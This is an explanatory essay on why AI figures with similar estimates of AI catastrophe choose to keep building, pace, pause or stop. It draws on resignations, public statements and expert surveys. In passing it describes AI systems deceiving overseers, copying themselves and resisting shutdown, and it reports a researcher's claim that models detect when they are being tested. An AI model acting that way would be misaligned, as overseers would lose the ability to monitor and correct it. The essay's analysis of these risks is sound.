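# Why people with similar estimates of AI catastrophe take opposite strategic positions

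## Catastrophe estimates and the strategies people hold alongside them

People who build or study artificial intelligence often publicly give a percentage for how likely they think it is to cause a catastrophe for humanity. This figure is usually called p(doom), where "p" stands for probability. The term has no agreed definition. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* notes that "doom" can mean the death of every human being, the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society. Speakers also often leave out the period they have in mind and what they assume about how governments will respond. So p(doom) is best read as a person's stated probability that AI leads to a catastrophe of some kind, at some time, under some conditions.

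Some people with high estimates run the companies whose products worry them. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has given a figure of 25%. Anthropic, like OpenAI and Google DeepMind, is a frontier lab, a company that trains the most capable AI models of its time. Others with estimates in the same range have resigned from such companies, campaigned for a pause or called for a halt. An outsider might expect the estimate alone to determine a person's strategy. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* asked whether readers would get on a plane at those odds, or build one and let others on.

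Two broad kinds of fear underlie these estimates. People could use powerful AI to make biological weapons or cripple infrastructure, or AI systems could escape human control by deceiving their overseers, copying themselves and resisting shutdown. The worst case in Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* involves recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and train their own successors with little or no human work. If this happened fast enough, it could produce AI far more capable than any human (superintelligence) before anyone had worked out how to get an AI system to pursue what its makers intend (alignment).

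### Why people put numbers on an event with no precedent

A p(doom) is a credence, meaning how strongly a person believes that AI will cause a catastrophe, expressed as a probability. Unlike an airline's accident rate, which is the number of crashes divided by the number of flights, a credence describes someone's state of mind, so two well-informed people can hold different ones without either having miscounted anything.

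Credences must still be consistent with one another. The blogger Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, gives a 25% chance that AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs arrives by 2027, a 50% chance by 2034 and a 75% chance by 2045. This implies a 25% chance that it arrives between 2027 and 2034, and another 25% chance that it arrives after 2045 or never. Forecasters can also check credences against events if there are enough of them, since about one in ten of the things a person called 10% likely should happen, but they can't check estimates of human extinction this way.

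Some people estimate the chance of AI catastrophe by intuition. Others list the things that might save humanity: nobody manages to build superintelligence, governments forbid it, its goals turn out to be harmless, or people catch and disable the dangerous systems. They then estimate the conditional probability of each one failing, given that the earlier ones have failed, and multiply these probabilities together. If each of the four has a 50% chance of failing, the product is about 6%. If each has an 80% chance, it is about 41%. Nobody has data that would distinguish 50% from 80% for any of the four, so a person could honestly defend either result.

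People disagree even about how likely superintelligence is to arrive soon. *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research*, a philosopher's post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that nothing in principle prevents superintelligence, that nobody can be confident it is more than a decade away, and that a reasonable person should therefore give it at least a 1% chance of arriving within five years. A commenter under *The basic argument for AI safety*, on the same forum, answers that superintelligence might arrive in any of a great many decades, so the chance for any one decade is very small. Neither writer has a track record to cite. The commenter's rule would suit a decade chosen at random, but it is harder to apply to one in which several large companies are trying to build superintelligence.

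Critics regard numerical estimates of AI catastrophe as false precision. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, calls p(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign" and quotes the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who argue that forecasters of AI extinction have no special knowledge, evidence or models behind their hunches. She also describes a late-2022 exercise in which the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 experts in AI and forecasting about threats to humanity. On extinction caused by AI before 2100, the answers within nearly every group ran from 0% to about 75%. The highest median of any group was 4.75%, well below the figures that make headlines, though AI has changed a great deal in the four years since. In July 2026, researchers from MIT and the University of Queensland published a survey of 272 experts on risks broader than extinction. According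 to Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026), those experts saw a one-in-five chance that within five years AI would gain dangerous weapons capabilities or cause mass harm that could kill millions.

Most people who give estimates of AI catastrophe concede their critics' point that the numbers are guesses. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate whose research underlies much of modern AI, told CNN that anyone who estimates such probabilities "is really just making a wild guess", Axios reported. In September 2026 he told the BBC that 10% was a not unreasonable figure and 1% a silly one, but that nobody knows how to make a proper estimate, according to 凤凰网科技's *“AI教父”辛顿：AI灾难越来越近* (2026). When Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, complained that Hinton's figure was based on neither science nor research, Hinton replied that he was not predicting anything and wanted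 to convey that something extremely serious had a real chance of happening, according to 字母榜's *辛顿回怼黄仁勋* (2026).

Geoffrey Irving, formerly chief scientist of the UK government's AI Security Institute, gives a slightly different reason. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026), he disclaims precision and uses his 50% to say that several of the most basic debates about AI safety remain open, and will probably stay open until it is too late to change course.

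An estimate given in words, such as "very low", is harder to compare with other people's estimates than a number is. TMZ's *OpenAI's Sam Altman Won't Put a Number on A.I. Wiping Out Humanity* (2026) reported that Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told a reporter in July 2026 that the odds of AI wiping out humanity were "very low" but would not give a figure or a range.

### The estimates themselves

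Second-hand reports can easily get these figures wrong. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, posted on X in support of Jacob Coxon, a colleague who had just resigned. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at over 10%. 凤凰网科技 attributed the figure to Coxon. Shendruk quoted it correctly but a few lines later gave the deadline as 2030. Fox Business' *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'* quotes Hubinger directly, including his remark that the risk from present models is low and that his worry is superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement.

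Amodei gave his 25% estimate on stage at a conference, when asked for his p(doom). He said he hated the term and put the chance that things go "really, really well" at 75%, according to Axios' *Amodei on AI*. His earlier estimate was 10% to 25%.

The estimate of Elon Musk, whose companies develop the Grok models, is harder to establish because reports of it differ. IBTimes UK's *'Humans Won't Be in Charge in 10 Years'* (2026) reports that he maintained in a July 2026 interview with *The Economist* that the risk of catastrophe was between 10% and 20%. In 赵's *马斯克最新访谈*, a Chinese report of the same interview, the interviewer proposes the range and Musk does not dispute it. Two months after the interview, Musk told Chinese state television that a prosperous future had a 90% chance and that nobody should ignore the other 10%. The transcript in 陈's *央视财经专访埃隆·马斯克，完整视频来了！* (2026) describes that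 10% as a risk of "being replaced".

Alex Turner, a former research scientist at Google DeepMind, told a summit in October 2026 that AI had a one-in-three chance of killing humanity within ten years, as EconoTimes' *Alex Turner Puts AI’s 10-Year Risk of Killing Humanity* reported.

In the table, quotation marks show a speaker's own English words; the other entries are paraphrases.

| Speaker | Role | Date | Estimate | Source |
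|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | Chief executive, Anthropic | September 2025 | "25% chance that things go really, really badly" | Axios |
| Elon Musk | Head of Tesla and SpaceX; develops Grok | July 2026 | 10% to 20% risk of an AI-driven catastrophe | IBTimes UK |
| Elon Musk | As above | September 2026 | 10% risk of "being replaced" (translated), against 90% for a prosperous future | 陈 |
| Sam Altman | Chief executive, OpenAI | July 2026 | "very low", with no number | TMZ |
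| Evan Hubinger | Head of Alignment Science, Anthropic | September 2026 | ">10% within the next decade" that AI kills all humans | Fox Business |
| Geoffrey Irving | Chief scientist, Resolution; formerly UK AI Security Institute | October 2026 | "about a 50% chance we all die" | Irving |
| Geoffrey Hinton | AI pioneer; left Google in 2023 | October 2026 | 10% to 20% chance of human extinction in the coming decades | 字母榜 |
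| Alex Turner | Formerly Google DeepMind | October 2026 | One in three within ten years that AI kills humanity | EconoTimes |

The full spread of opinion is wider. Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety researcher, has put the probability of AI doom at 99.99%, while Yann LeCun, who founded AMI Labs, thinks it much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. In October 2026, Demis Hassabis, the chair of Google DeepMind, gave a timeline rather than odds. He expects artificial general intelligence, AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities, within two to three years, according to 程's *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了* (2026).

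### What people propose to do

People at one end would build as fast as money and computing power allow and deal with safety along the way. Others close to them keep building while asking for regulation or some other outside check. Musk's 2026 statements put him in this second group. He wants the leading companies to review one another's models because he thinks government officials lack the technical background to judge whether a model is fit for release. He also suggested to his Chinese interviewer that a working group might study AI safety regulation across countries. Hassabis is difficult to place. TechRadar's *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for 'urgent action'* reports that he wants action before general intelligence arrives, yet by October he was arguing that regulating something nobody fully understands will almost certainly produce the wrong rules, and that wrong rules do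 more harm than none (程).

Pacing means slowing the growth of AI capabilities without stopping it, so that safety work can keep up. Turner urged companies to do this by slowing their largest training runs, the long computations that produce a new model.

A pause goes further, and can be coordinated, unilateral or conditional. In a coordinated pause, several companies and countries agree to halt or limit frontier development together. In a unilateral pause, one company or country halts without prior agreement from others. US Vice President JD Vance raised the standard worry about a unilateral pause in an interview quoted by Axios, asking what would happen if America paused and China did not. A conditional pause starts or continues only if others also stop, so a company can offer one without committing to halt alone. Irving writes that the time to pause is now.

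Beyond any pause lies stopping altogether. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a ban on superintelligence.

A person's estimate is a poor predictor of which of these positions they take. Musk and Hinton have both given a range of 10% to 20%. Asked whether he would board a rocket with those odds of exploding and killing him, Musk said yes, because AI seemed unstoppable and he could not stop it if he wanted to. Hinton said nobody would get into a car with a 10% chance of overturning. He left Google in 2023 so that he could talk freely about the risks, and he now calls for stronger global regulation. Hubinger, whose estimate overlaps with theirs, was leading an alignment team at Anthropic when he wrote that the company has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and is not clearly on track to have one.

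Altman, by contrast, gave the lowest estimate in the table but also talks of slowing down. Six weeks after calling the odds very low, he said he would pause or stop development if he had to, and he alluded to a pact with other companies to slow down (Shontell, 2026, *Sam Altman addresses AI doomsday fears in new interview*). He may have grown more worried in between.

Irving and Turner have the highest estimates, and both want development to slow or halt. But Amodei, whose 25% is not far below Turner's one in three, runs a frontier lab. Seven people who drew press attention for what they said about extinction are also not a sound basis for inferring a trend.

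Several other beliefs might explain why people with similar estimates take opposite positions. Each is a possible crux, a belief that would change a person's position if it changed. Two people who both say 10% may have different catastrophes, time periods or conditions in mind. Someone who keeps building AI may believe in replaceability, the idea that others would do the same work if one person or company stopped. Some may be confident that their own presence at a frontier lab makes the outcome safer. People may disagree about whether companies and governments could agree on a coordinated pause and verify compliance, and about whether a pause would lower the risk if it held. Some may accept a larger chance of disaster than others would in exchange for what AI could bring. People may also choose the numbers they state publicly more for their effect on an audience than to report beliefs they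 act on.

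## People with similar estimates who acted in opposite ways

People who act on these beliefs usually explain why, and their explanations are the natural place to look for cruxes. Someone's public reason may not be the one that moved them, but they were at least willing to defend it.

### Coxon leaves Anthropic, and Hubinger and Marks stay

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced his resignation from Anthropic in seven posts on X. He had worked for three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, on pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns by predicting enormous amounts of text. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives". He did not give a probability of catastrophe. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* reports his claims that AI's own developers sincerely think it could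 wipe out humanity by the end of the decade, and that executives express fear in private but choose sensible-sounding words for the press.

Coxon faulted the two companies for different things. At OpenAI, he wrote, many people "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". He thinks people at Anthropic do understand the stakes but believe that no rival will act responsibly, so they must get to superintelligence first despite the risk. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, adds that this theory also assumes the most responsible company has the best chance of working out how to build such a system safely. If Coxon is right, a frightening enough briefing might change minds at OpenAI but would do little at Anthropic, where the staff are already frightened and would instead have to change their beliefs about their competitors.

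Coxon's complaint about Anthropic was mostly a prediction. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had not seen the company compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but that "if you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners". He also said that paranoia about OpenAI and China, which sometimes felt excessive, helped colleagues justify pressing on. Models had also become harder to monitor, because they now routinely detect when they are being tested. That difficulty and the pressure to win together led him to quit. He left after only four months, two months before his shares would have vested, so he had little time to see how the company behaves under pressure.

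Coxon's argument about who should decide doesn't depend on how Anthropic behaves. Anthropic's staff could be right that they are the most careful builders and still have no authority to take this gamble on everyone else's behalf. The blogger paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*, quotes Coxon's fifth post, which says that the endgame of AI development "should not be launched from a private company's Slack" (its internal chat). In the sixth, Coxon wrote that a solution might require sacrifices such as "a temporary ban on improving model capabilities". The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* points out that he never called the safety work at either company fake, only inadequate to the pressure around it. He left the industry and asked researchers still at the labs whether they should keep their heads down because "it's happening anyway" or call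 for different conditions.

Hubinger publicly backed him almost immediately, in the post with his estimate of over 10%, but wrote very little there about why he stays at Anthropic. The closest he comes to giving a reason is his belief that Anthropic "is trying its best". The Next Web infers that he finds the race argument good enough to keep working there, which may be true, but Hubinger did not write that. He has said elsewhere that one of his team's core responsibilities is finding places where Anthropic might be making a safety mistake, and someone could think that job was worth doing regardless of their view of the race.

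Joe Benton, who worked under Hubinger, writes in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026) that Hubinger is sincere about his estimate and has worked on these problems for almost a decade, since long before language models made anyone rich. That is decent evidence that Hubinger's fear is real, but it doesn't explain why someone with that fear should work inside a frontier lab rather than outside one.

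Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's Cognitive Oversight team, wrote in a personal capacity that AI companies keep developing AI because of commercial incentives and because they believe they are racing less responsible developers, who would abuse the technology or build it less safely. He himself does safety research at Anthropic because he hopes it will reduce the chance of extinction or something similarly bad. He wrote that existing methods can nudge an AI system towards better behaviour, but none can robustly align it. The plan, "insofar as there is a plan", is to make AI systems good enough at alignment training that they can align their successors better than people can align the present ones.

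Marks also wants to slow down. In July 2026 he signed an open letter in which, Nolan reports, more than 1,300 employees of frontier labs called for tools to deliberately slow automated AI development. So his decision to stay doesn't mean he is content with the pace. Nor does Coxon's decision to leave show that Coxon is the more worried of the two, and neither gave a number that would settle the question.

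The three men agree that AI could kill everyone, possibly within years, and that nobody knows how to align a superintelligence. Coxon and Marks also give similar accounts of why Anthropic keeps going. They disagree about what effect one employee's work has. Their jobs may explain some of this disagreement, since pretraining makes models more capable while safety research is supposed to make them less dangerous. A pretraining researcher and a safety researcher with identical beliefs could therefore make opposite choices about whether to stay, without either being inconsistent.

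The job can't be the whole explanation, because Benton was a safety researcher too and left about two weeks before Coxon. He was moving to METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI companies' systems. He writes that many safety researchers at the labs feel trapped, because less conscientious people will take their place if they stop, and they risk taking part in enormous harm if they continue. Benton thinks that even holding progress at today's pace could be a win, but he doubts that politicians will find the will to restrain AI while nobody outside the companies can see what the most advanced systems are doing. He wants to show that outside checks are possible. He and Marks have the same aim and a similar view of the danger, but they disagree about where a safety researcher is most useful.

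People who resign don't all want the same thing either. Jan Leike quit as a head of alignment research at OpenAI in May 2024, complaining that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and went to Anthropic. Two years later, Coxon thought Anthropic was part of the problem.

Amodei then told CNN that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. The day before, he had published an essay in favour of pacing, which he wrote "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". paddo concludes that the two men never disagreed about the danger, only about "who gets to hold the wheel". That fits Coxon's fifth post well but his sixth less well, because the choice between temporarily banning capability improvements and only slowing them also depends on what would work. Two people could disagree about that however much they trusted whoever was in charge.

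### Musk signs a pause letter and founds a frontier lab

In March 2023 Elon Musk signed an open letter organised by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies. The signatories called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public, verifiable and binding on every key developer, and wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not act quickly.

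Musk had registered a new AI company, xAI, earlier the same month. He announced it in July, and it released its first Grok model in November.

At the launch, he explained that he would pause superintelligence if he could, but that this did not seem realistic, so xAI would build it, he hoped in a good way. By that he meant making the AI as curious about the universe as possible, so that it would want to keep humanity around because a world with people is more interesting than one without them. Three years later, when he said he would board the hypothetical rocket, he was still saying that he would prefer a pause but that it did not seem realistic.

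Musk did not necessarily contradict himself by signing the letter and then founding xAI, though many people think he did. The letter called for everybody to stop together and did not commit its signatories to stopping alone, so Musk could favour a coordinated pause, expect it to fail and start building without changing his mind. The first Grok model was also weaker than GPT-4, so xAI stayed within the letter's limit during the proposed six-month pause.

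A less charitable reading is that Musk wanted his competitors to pause while he caught up. A newcomer that can't yet match GPT-4 gives up nothing by supporting a ban on more powerful models. The dates fit both readings equally well, and Musk's later figures don't settle which is right, because a person can be sincerely worried and also want to win. On either reading, he added one more company that would have to agree before a coordinated pause could work.

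Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited researchers in deep learning, shared Musk's fear and signed the same letter in March 2023. When the labs ignored it, Musk chose to compete with them, because he trusted himself to build AI and didn't trust them. Bengio kept campaigning for regulation, and in 2025 he launched LawZero, a non-profit that works on safer designs for AI.

### Hinton leaves Google, and laboratory heads with similar numbers keep building

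Geoffrey Hinton left Google in May 2023, after a decade there, saying he wanted to talk about the dangers of AI without considering how his words would affect the company. He also said Google had acted very responsibly. His departure differed from Coxon's, though the press often groups the two, because Hinton had no quarrel with his employer's conduct and did not ask his colleagues to follow him. He was also 75 and said he was getting too old for detailed technical work, so his exit is poor evidence about what a mid-career researcher with the same estimate should do.

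Geoffrey Hinton did not sign the pause letter that Musk signed, because he thought that if people in America stopped working on AI, people in China would not. That spring, Hinton was about to leave a frontier lab but thought a pause was hopeless, while Musk had signed the letter and was about to launch a lab of his own. Inferring their views on a pause from where they chose to work would therefore give the wrong answer for both.

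Hinton said at the time that he consoled himself with the ordinary excuse that if he had not done the work, somebody else would have. Executives of AI companies use the same replaceability argument as a reason to carry on, whereas Hinton applied it to work he had already done and still chose to leave.

The laboratory heads agree with Hinton more than their actions suggest. Benton points out that the chief executives of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. They did so by signing a one-sentence statement in May 2023, which Hinton also signed. Amodei's estimate is, if anything, higher than Hinton's.

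Like Hinton, Amodei left an AI company. According to Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*, he was among the group that quit OpenAI in 2021 to form Anthropic, which has long presented itself as the more responsible and safety-minded of the leading developers. Hinton left to speak independently, while Amodei left to start a laboratory of his own. The two men may well agree about the size of the danger, but their choices suggest they disagree about whether freedom to speak about the technology or control over how some of it gets built is more useful to a worried person.

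The evidence is mixed on whether working at a lab keeps people quiet. Coxon's claim that executives tone down their fears for the press supports Hinton. Hubinger's post is evidence against him, since Hubinger wrote it while leading a research team at Anthropic. But that was one company in 2026, after a colleague had already said the most alarming things, so it doesn't show what Google would have tolerated in 2023.

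Leaving does not guarantee an audience either. Fortune (2026) noted that more senior and more credentialed people had given some version of Coxon's warning at least four times since 2023, and his stood out more for its reach than for its argument.

### Christiano joins OpenAI's board, and Irving argues for a pause

In September 2026, the same week that Coxon resigned, Paul Christiano joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI's business. He had led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and did foundational work there on reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. He then founded the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, and later evaluated frontier models for the US government.

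Christiano's stated view of the danger is about as stark as Coxon's. He expects humanity to permanently lose control of superintelligence if anyone builds it before alignment becomes more robust, Axios reports, and he thinks most people could then die. This claim is conditional and doesn't include a probability that anyone will build superintelligence or that alignment will fail to improve in time. His overall estimate of the risk is 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three years. He presents both figures as subjective beliefs, not the output of a model.

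Geoffrey Irving's estimate of about a 50% chance that everyone dies is a much higher figure, but it has no three-year limit. If the risk stayed at 15% in every three-year period, the total would pass 50% in about 13 years. The two estimates could therefore be compatible, though Christiano has not said that he expects a constant rate.

Irving and Christiano wrote a 2018 paper with Amodei proposing that AI systems argue against each other in front of a human judge, so that people could supervise machines that know more than they do. Both later worked on AI safety for a government. By late 2026, Amodei ran a frontier lab, Christiano had joined the board that oversees a rival lab, and Irving was writing that it was time to pause, even for a company that would have to do it alone.

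Christiano joined OpenAI because he thinks it could reduce the risk significantly if it rises to the occasion. He does not think the industry, OpenAI included, is on track to bring the risk down to an acceptable level, and he believes this will take coordination within and between countries. In the meantime, he believes developers can do a great deal by improving their safeguards, slowing down where necessary, sharing evidence about risks and working towards common standards. He asked people not to treat his joining as an endorsement or a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices.

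The OpenAI Foundation gave Christiano a seat on its Safety and Security Committee, which oversees safety and security across OpenAI, but he is a non-voting observer on the board of the business. The committee can require safety measures, including halting a model's release. That power is substantial, but it may come late in the process, because Christiano's main worry is rapid recursive self-improvement, which a company could let happen on its own computers without releasing anything. According to Nolan, OpenAI told reporters in September that it had begun training on 28 August, before Christiano arrived, a model significantly more powerful than its best public one.

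Christiano remains a senior technical adviser at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, but because of the appointment he will now recuse himself there from everything to do with OpenAI and from all model evaluations. He has therefore given up some of his ability to judge frontier models from the outside in order to help oversee one developer from within. Two weeks earlier, Benton had made almost the opposite choice.

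Irving still works on alignment too, at Resolution, which is not a frontier lab. He argues, in a podcast that Reed summarises, that researchers have badly neglected the theory of alignment because AI companies have done so well by trial and error. Resolution plans to have mathematicians, physicists and computer scientists work on the theory with heavy help from AI. The work appeals to Irving partly because a negative result would be useful. Showing that an approach to alignment runs into a fundamental obstacle could justify slowing down, or rule out an unsafe way of training models. He still expects extraordinarily fast scientific progress if superintelligence turns out to be aligned.

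Christiano and Irving agree that alignment is unsolved, that superintelligence without it could kill most or all people, and that developers may have to slow down. Their positions are compatible in principle, since a member of OpenAI's safety committee could press for a pause. They differ on timing and on where to apply pressure. Christiano thinks a developer should slow down when necessary, and has gone to work helping one developer judge when that is. Irving sees no sense in waiting for answers he expects to come too late.

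## Whether two equal numbers describe the same risk

The simplest explanation for these opposite choices is that the estimates only look alike. Two people who both say 10% may have different events, time frames, or conditions in mind, and one may hold the estimate more firmly than the other.

### Event, period, condition and firmness

Paul Christiano's estimates vary widely depending on the event. In 2023 he put the chance of an AI takeover at 22%. He put the chance that most humans die within ten years of the arrival of AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete at 20%, and nearly half of that came from causes other than a takeover, such as more destructive wars. He put the chance that humanity irreversibly messes up its future in the same ten years at 46%. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a review of the dangers of AI, gives only the last of these figures, in a list where Hinton has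 10% to 20%. Christiano looks more than twice as worried as Hinton in that list, although the 20% chance he gave of most humans dying is within Hinton's range.

The period an estimate covers matters just as much. A 10% chance of extinction by 2100, if the risk were the same every year, would amount to only about 1.4% per decade. Hardly anyone expects the risk to be constant, since most of the scenarios depend on when superintelligence arrives. Still, a person who says 10% by 2100 and a person who says 10% within ten years clearly disagree about how urgent the problem is. Even colleagues who agree with each other may use different periods. Coxon warned about the end of the decade, some four years away, while Hubinger backed him with a figure for the next ten years.

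Conditions are harder to spot because speakers often don't state them. Leaving aside catastrophes caused by weaker systems, the overall risk is the chance that somebody builds superintelligence multiplied by the chance of catastrophe if they do. In an invented example, one person thinks superintelligence has a 20% chance of arriving within ten years and a 50% chance of causing catastrophe if it does. Another puts those chances at 90% and 11%. Both would report a p(doom) of about 10%. If a company then announced that it had built superintelligence, the first person's estimate would jump to 50%, while the second's would rise only to 11%. Before any such announcement, the first has good reason to try to stop anyone from building it, while the second may regard that as hopeless and work on making superintelligence safer.

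Estimates also often depend on how hard people try to prevent the catastrophe, so one person can honestly give two different numbers. In 2023, Christiano put the probability that AI systems built by humans would take over at 15%, assuming realistic efforts to prevent it. With no effort, he thought it would be more like 50%, though he added that "no effort" was not a fully coherent idea.

Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed the audience before a Harvard talk about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares, who co-wrote the book and is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave the talk. The survey asked for the chance that AI causes extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, assuming that AI companies proceed "largely unimpeded by external intervention". The median answer was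 in the 40% to 60% band. AI researchers who answered the same question in 2023, without the assumption, gave a median of 5%. The assumption probably accounts for some of that gap, but people who choose to attend a talk about this book are not typical, and AI had advanced a lot between the two surveys.

The same audience also shows how easily these estimates can change. After about an hour of talk, discussion and questions, 33% of the 89 people who completed both surveys chose a higher band than before and 7% chose a lower one. Of the 15 who had known only a little about the subject, nine moved up and none moved down. Eight of the ten self-described experts stayed in the same band. Some people may have changed their answers out of politeness to the speaker, though the survey was anonymous.

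Specialists can be unsure of their numbers too. Christiano wrote that he might say 50% one day, 66% the next and 33% the day after, usually without having learned anything new. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) puts Hinton's estimate at 50%, far above the 10% to 20% that most reports give. Axios notes that people inside a lab may use 10% as shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology. Someone who is unsure of their 10% estimate has more to gain from waiting for better evidence before committing to a strategy with major drawbacks than someone who is confident in the same estimate. But being unsure isn't always a reason to carry on in the meantime. Irving claims no precision for his 50%, and he still wants developers to pause.

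### Amodei's 25% and Hubinger's 10%

Amodei's estimate is more than twice Hubinger's minimum, but we can't tell from his words whether he is the more worried of the two. In the interview where he gave things a 25% chance of going "really, really badly", he named no event and no deadline. He also gave them a 75% chance of going "really, really well", which leaves no chance of a merely disappointing future, so he was either speaking loosely or using at least one of the categories very broadly.

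Reporters interpreted Amodei's 25% estimate differently. Axios explained p(doom) as the chance that AI destroys humanity. TechRadar's *Anthropic's CEO gives 'a 25% chance things go really, really badly'* took the 25% to mean a society-ending disaster, and included misuse of AI among the possible causes. Windows Central's *Anthropic CEO warns of a 25% chance* linked the figure to job losses and security risks. Amodei had talked about unemployment in the same interview but did not say it was part of the 25%.

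His other statements suggest that he has a broad category of outcomes in mind. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes his earlier estimate of a 10% to 25% chance of something going "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization". That sounds much worse than unemployment, but it need not mean that everyone dies. Axios reports that in a January 2026 essay he warned of massive job losses and of a "country of geniuses", 50 million AI minds which he said any competent security official should regard as a danger. His 25% seems to cover loss of control and threats to national security, and perhaps economic upheaval if it is severe enough.

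Nobody but Amodei knows the proportions. The table uses invented figures to show two ways of reaching 25%. The outcomes don't overlap, so their probabilities can be added.

| Outcome | First invented breakdown | Second invented breakdown |
|---|---|---|
| AI kills everyone within ten years | 3% | 14% |
| AI kills everyone later | 2% | 4% |
| People survive but permanently lose control to AI | 6% | 4% |
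| People use AI to wage a ruinous war or set up a lasting dictatorship | 9% | 2% |
| Mass unemployment leads to lasting social collapse | 5% | 1% |
| Total | 25% | 25% |

In the first breakdown, the total risk of extinction is 5%, and only 3% falls within ten years. Hubinger puts the risk of extinction within ten years at over 10%, so his estimate would be more than three times Amodei's, even though his headline number is lower. In the second breakdown, the two men could agree completely, and Amodei's public statements are consistent with either one.

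Hubinger's "over 10%" is a lower bound, and it covers only the death of all humans. He gave no estimate for futures in which people survive under the control of AI systems, so he could well put the chance of things going really badly higher than Amodei does.

Someone who believed the first breakdown would have reason to put much of their effort into who controls AI and how people live once it does their jobs, since those two outcomes make up 14 of the 25 points. Amodei campaigns on both. TechRadar mentions his opposition to exporting high-end chips to China, and Windows Central quotes his suggestion of taxing AI companies to support people who lose work. This is only weak evidence for the first breakdown, because someone who believed the second could want the same policies.

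### What surveys of AI researchers have measured

A survey can at least ask everyone the same question. The best-known one on this subject is from autumn 2023, when AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, wrote to about 20,000 people who had published at six leading AI venues. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that 2,778 replied, or 15%. To test how much wording mattered, the researchers randomly gave each respondent one of three versions of a question about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

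| What the respondents estimated | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause this outcome | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causes this outcome | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances cause this outcome within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

None of the three versions is about extinction alone, although *The AI Risk Spectrum* presents the 14.4% as an extinction risk. The means are far above the medians because a minority gave very high answers. For the first version, the middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%.

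The second version describes only one of the ways AI advances could cause the outcome, so it can't be more likely than the first, but its median was twice as high. Perhaps mentioning loss of control gave people a concrete story to imagine. The 100-year limit made little difference.

Nearly all respondents also answered a fourth question, in which they had to assume that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They divided 100% among outcomes ranging from extremely good to extremely bad, with human extinction as the example of the worst. Assuming such machines exist should, if anything, raise estimates of disaster, yet the mean for the worst outcome was only 9%. Respondents may have given lower answers because they had to leave room for the good outcomes. Grace and colleagues also cite an experiment in which college graduates' estimates of the existential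 risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million, depending on how the researchers asked. The graduates estimated much lower risks after seeing the odds of some other rare events. If wording alone can change estimates this much, the difference between one public figure's 10% and another's 20% may not mean anything.

Critics have mostly attacked the survey on other grounds. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports the complaint that a preoccupation with speculative futures distracts from harms AI already does, such as discrimination. Others suspect that worried researchers were more eager to reply. AI Impacts replies in its *FAQ* that the invitation did not mention risk, and that respondents who had thought little or not at all about the social impact of smarter-than-human machines had the same 5% median as everyone else. This is a good answer to the suspicion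 about who replied, but the number is still just as sensitive to wording.

These results are now dated. AI Impacts repeated the survey in 2024 but had not yet published the results when it wrote that defence in 2025. In February 2026, 59 people attending a summit for leaders in existential risk and AI safety gave a median of 25% for extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. They were there because they worry about such risks, so the median is weak evidence of what AI researchers in general think. One respondent fit the pattern in the first invented breakdown, putting extinction itself below 10% but seeing a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which they thought might not even make the future bad.

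People may also give similar numbers because they have read the same numbers. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 AI models the first of the 2023 questions. The median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%, a far narrower range than the researchers'. The models referred to surveys, experts or forecasters in 18% of their explanations. Kauk concludes that they are probably repeating published estimates rather than judging independently. A researcher who says "10% to 20%" may also be partly repeating what respectable people in the field say.

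### Field's survey of why experts disagree

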